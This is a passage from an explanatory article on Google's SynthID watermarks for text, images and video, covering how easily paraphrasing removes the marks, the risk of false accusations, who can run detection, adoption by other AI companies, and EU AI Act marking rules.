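Nobody outside Google has published comparable tests of Gemini itself. The four groups used other models and public code, without Google's keys, settings or production detector. Nemecek and colleagues note that Gemini gives a verdict but no score, which rules out this kind of measurement. Their tests, like those of Han and colleagues and of Tamim and Khan, relied on averages of the g-values, while Google may use the more powerful Bayesian detector.

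The percentages could therefore be much higher or lower for Gemini. A better detector or longer answers would raise them, and a model with less choice at each step would lower them. But in the published method, editing affects the seeds in the same way whatever the model or key. If Gemini's watermark works as published, no detector can recover a signal from runs of tokens that editing has removed or changed.

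### The risk of false accusation

A detector that misses paraphrased text lets some people pass off AI writing as their own, while a false positive can get an innocent person accused. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that even a 1% false positive rate is probably too high for education, and several of the measured rates are much higher.

Tamim and Khan's detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 9.7%), including a standard typing-test sentence. When Nemecek and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.515, the detector flagged 27.5% of summaries of unmarked Gemma texts and 32.9% of summaries of marked texts, so a positive result was very weak evidence that the original text was marked.

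These false positives are largely what chance would produce in short texts, not evidence that some people naturally write like a watermarked model. With 30 layers, a threshold of 0.515 flags 1% of unmarked texts at 200 tokens but roughly 28% at 13 tokens, about the length of a very short summary. A separate threshold for each text length would prevent most of these errors, but a teacher using a ready-made detector depends on its operator to set one.

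Editing also makes a positive result less reliable, even when the threshold is right for the text's length. In a school where 5% of essays carry the watermark, about 82% of flagged essays would be watermarked, given the rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured on unedited text. If every student ran their essay through Dipper first, that share would fall to about 12%, because the detector would catch few watermarked essays and flag 2.4% of the others.

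*Watermarking* proposes a stricter way of setting thresholds, called conformal calibration. The operator compares a text's score with the scores of known examples edited in similar ways, and sets separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to the AI and wrongly clearing it. This can keep false accusations below a chosen rate if the examples resemble the texts being checked. It can't restore a watermark that paraphrasing has removed. It also can't rule out deliberate forgery, which researchers have shown to be possible, so a school would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

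## The video watermark, and who can check either mark

Video gives a watermark much more room than text does. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 frames, each with around a million pixels even at a modest resolution, and software can change many of those pixels slightly without anyone noticing. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said only that the video watermark extends its image and audio method to every frame. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, October 2025) gives a fuller account of the image method, describing the system that marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery.

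### How the image method works

SynthID-Text marks text by influencing the model as it writes, while the image system adds its mark to a finished picture. Google can therefore use one system for all its image generators and one detector for all their output. But the mark changes every picture slightly, and Google has to keep the change too faint to see. Marking also takes extra time, although much of the work for video can be done while the video is being generated.

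One neural network, the encoder, adds the mark, and another, the decoder, looks for it. Let x be an image, f(x) the encoder's marked copy, g the decoder's verdict (+1 for marked, −1 for unmarked) and τ a random everyday edit, such as a crop or JPEG compression. Training aims to minimise this quantity, averaged over many images and edits:

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

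Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong verdict, so the first term penalizes missed marks and the second penalizes false alarms. The condition keeps d, the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, within a limit ε. A higher ε allows a mark that survives more editing but is easier to see. Because both terms include τ, the networks learn to handle the edits that the designers included in training, but not necessarily others.

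Some images, like some sentences, are harder to watermark than others. A nearly uniform image, a simple logo or a piece of pixel art has little detail to hide a signal in, and Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving some of these unmarked.

The mark can also carry a short message, called a payload, which is 136 bits long in the version for outside partners. When several companies share the system, the payload can distinguish one company's output from another's.

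### What the image tests measured

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version, SynthID-O, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, including rotations, noise, filters, added text and compression. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images on average, with every edit at its strongest setting. Under those conditions it caught 99.72% of marked images, while the best rival method caught 83.37%. Its detection rate was lowest for combinations of edits, at 98.06%. In a separate study with 1,000 generated images, people reported fewer new visible flaws from SynthID-O than from any of the other methods.

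These detection rates are far higher than the ones that outside researchers measured for edited text, even though the false positive rate was ten times lower. But Google tested its own system, and the results are for still images, so the 99.72% figure doesn't measure how often its detector recognises an edited Veo clip. Video compression stores many frames as changes from neighbouring ones, which could damage a faint signal in ways that a test on still images wouldn't reveal. A clip also gives the detector many frames, though, so it can miss the mark in some and still recognise the clip.

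Even for images, the strongest settings in the test represent heavy everyday editing rather than a deliberate attack. An attacker may be able to remove the mark by having another generative model redraw the picture. Gowal and colleagues made their system robust to weak versions of this attack but wrote that perfect security is impossible. Ordinary handling can also defeat the mark. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, found that the detector missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image.

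### Checking images, video and audio

On 20 May 2025, a year after the Veo announcement, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) introduced a website for checking images, audio, video and text. Journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waitlist. According to a footnote, detection for video and text would follow "in the coming weeks".

Google then let ordinary users check for the marks. Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced image checks on 20 November 2025 in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, and video checks followed in December. Google says Gemini examines a clip's audio and visuals separately and reports which segments carry the mark. For example, it might find the mark in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds but not in the visuals. This helps when someone has added a fake voice to a real video.

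| Medium | Portal for testers, May 2025 | Gemini app | Public detector, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Yes | Since November 2025 | Yes |
| Video | Promised within weeks | Since December 2025 | Yes |
| Audio | Yes | Added later | Yes |
| Text | Promised within weeks | Not listed | No |

According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the app allows a user about ten checks of each medium in 24 hours, and a video must be shorter than 90 seconds. Gemini also combines the detector's result with "its own reasoning" about the file, so a user could mistake the chatbot's guess for a watermark reading.

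More seriously, Google tells users on the same help page that if Gemini finds no mark, Google AI did not create or edit the image or video. That doesn't follow, since Google admits later on the page that many alterations can make the mark undetectable. Someone who relied on the first statement could wrongly conclude that a heavily edited Veo clip wasn't made with Google AI.

On 7 October 2026, Google opened a new version of the detector website to everyone. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a way to recognise content from tools made by Google and its partners. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, reports that visitors have to sign in and that a positive result does not show whether AI created a file or only edited it.

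Google is more careful about negative results on this site. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to Google's FAQ, a missing mark does not entirely rule out AI, and the detector can, very rarely, flag unmarked content. But the documents Rijo examined give no accuracy rates. Even a very low false positive rate can produce many errors, since Google's tools handle more than a million checks a day. If half of those checks involved unmarked files and the false positive rate were 0.1%, as in the image test, the tools would raise about 500 false alarms a day.

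### How much content carries the mark

Kohli put Google's count of watermarked content at over 10 billion pieces in May 2025, and Kohli and Richardson put it at 20 billion that November. By 19 May 2026, the total had passed 100 billion images and videos, and by 7 October it had passed 180 billion, along with 240,000 years of audio. The last two totals imply that Google marked roughly 570 million items a day between those dates, or more than 500 for every check anyone ran.

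It isn't clear what Google counts as one item. Gowal and colleagues wrote of ten billion "images and video frames". An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second has 192 frames, so if Google counts frames separately, its totals greatly overstate the number of distinct works.

Nvidia was the first other company to adopt the mark, in early 2025, for videos from its Cosmos model. OpenAI followed in May 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* also lists the South Korean internet company Kakao as an adopter. Apple will join "soon", according to the headline of Romero (2026), *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*.

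OpenAI's decision is the most significant because it means that one website can check images from two of the largest AI companies. It also partly answers Axios's question from May 2024 about whether rivals would adopt Google's technique or develop their own. Meta has developed its own and runs a separate checker for its images. Constantin notes that Reuters found this checker missed cropped versions of Meta's own fakes. A person with a suspicious picture may therefore need several detectors.

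### Open code for text, but no public detector

Google had promised to release the code for SynthID-Text in summer 2024 but did so in October. The code lets developers mark text from models they run themselves, using their own keys, and detect those marks. It can't detect Gemini's marks, because Google keeps the keys for those secret. Digital Trends' *Google's AI detection tool is now available for anyone to try* therefore gave a misleading impression of the release.

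Scott Aaronson, who had devised a text watermark while working at OpenAI, said of the release in New Scientist that no known watermark is foolproof, but he thought this one could help catch some AI-generated misinformation and academic cheating. He also hoped that OpenAI and Anthropic would follow Google's lead.

The May 2024 announcement did not mention text from Gemini's programming interface (API), and for a long time it was unclear whether the watermark also covered it. ETH Zurich researchers ran the tests from *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* on API text from Gemini 1.5 Flash and found no watermark, which is consistent with the announcement.

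The best public evidence about later models is a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The developer of a small European game asked because EU law now required a mark on the game's AI-generated scenes. A Google employee replied that API text was not watermarked and that Google had no plans to change this. The employee later checked with the team and posted a correction, which another participant dated to 19 August. According to the correction, API text did carry the mark, as did text from AI Studio and Antigravity, two Google developer tools.

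I think the correction is probably right, since the employee had gone back to check, but it is weak evidence for anyone who has to prove compliance. Developers asked when the marking began and whether it covered particular models. In a later reply, Google staff said the company doesn't publish activation dates for each model and that forum replies are "informational and not legal advice". They referred developers to a Google Cloud documentation site.

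According to that reply, Google had no public or self-service tool for checking text from the Gemini API, and the detector website accepted only images, video and audio. A detection service for Google Cloud customers was in private preview for images, and support for text was in development with no release date. More than a year after Kohli had promised text detection within weeks, teachers and regulators still had no public way to check a suspicious document for the watermark.

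### Marking becomes a legal duty in the EU

The developers were asking about Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text it produces. This was a large change from the White House commitments of 2023, which were voluntary and left out text.

A code of practice explains how companies can comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Euractiv news report on the complaint that watermarks make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the code's drafting, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the threshold, discussed with major providers, was set at 200 tokens.

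Anthropic signed the code. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it commits to marking all text from Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026, worldwide and in every product, including its API. The law allows a transition period for older models. Anthropic also promised to help outsiders detect the marks, with details to follow. It acknowledged weaknesses much like SynthID-Text's. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, the mark can survive copying and some editing but may not work on short or factual passages.

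Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude marks text that it has only proofread, which the Act exempts. A positive result could then cast suspicion on someone who wrote an email and asked Claude to fix the spelling. I expect a method like SynthID-Text would leave only a faint mark in such an email, because a model that is mostly copying has few plausible options for the next word.

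OpenAI moved later and more cautiously. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. API customers could opt in immediately, and OpenAI was to begin marking ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that by OpenAI's own figures, its detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. These results are poor, but they give users a realistic idea of what the mark can do. Google has published no comparable figures for Gemini's text.

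### Should the text detector be public?

Security is one reason to restrict a detector. Anyone who can query it freely can keep editing a file until the mark disappears, or keep adjusting a human-made file until the detector flags it. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend measures such as limiting queries, and they warn that publishing the detector itself makes removal particularly easy. SynthID-Text also uses the same key to place and detect the mark, so if Google published Gemini's key, anyone could forge the watermark in text that Gemini never wrote.

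This is a good argument for keeping the key secret, but a much weaker one against a website that holds the key and returns only a verdict. Google already runs such a site for images, video and audio, with daily limits and a ban on bulk checking. Secrecy also does little to stop people from removing the text mark, because an ordinary paraphrase usually destroys it and they don't need a detector to know this.

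The risk of false accusations is a better reason for caution. Many people would use a public text detector on students' work, often on passages too short for a reliable result. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first, which would let them measure its errors before schools rely on it. Google could do the same, or decline to give a result for short texts.

Keeping the detector closed also limits oversight. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek and colleagues argued that watermarking risks becoming "symbolic compliance", in which companies satisfy a rule on paper without allowing effective oversight. They called for technical standards, independent audits and enforcement. Their criticism applies only partly to Google's image and video marks, because anyone can now check for them, although the public detector has no published error rates. It applies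 much more to the text mark. A European developer can tell a regulator that Gemini's text carries a watermark, but the only support for that claim in the forum thread is an employee's word, and neither of them has a public tool to test it.
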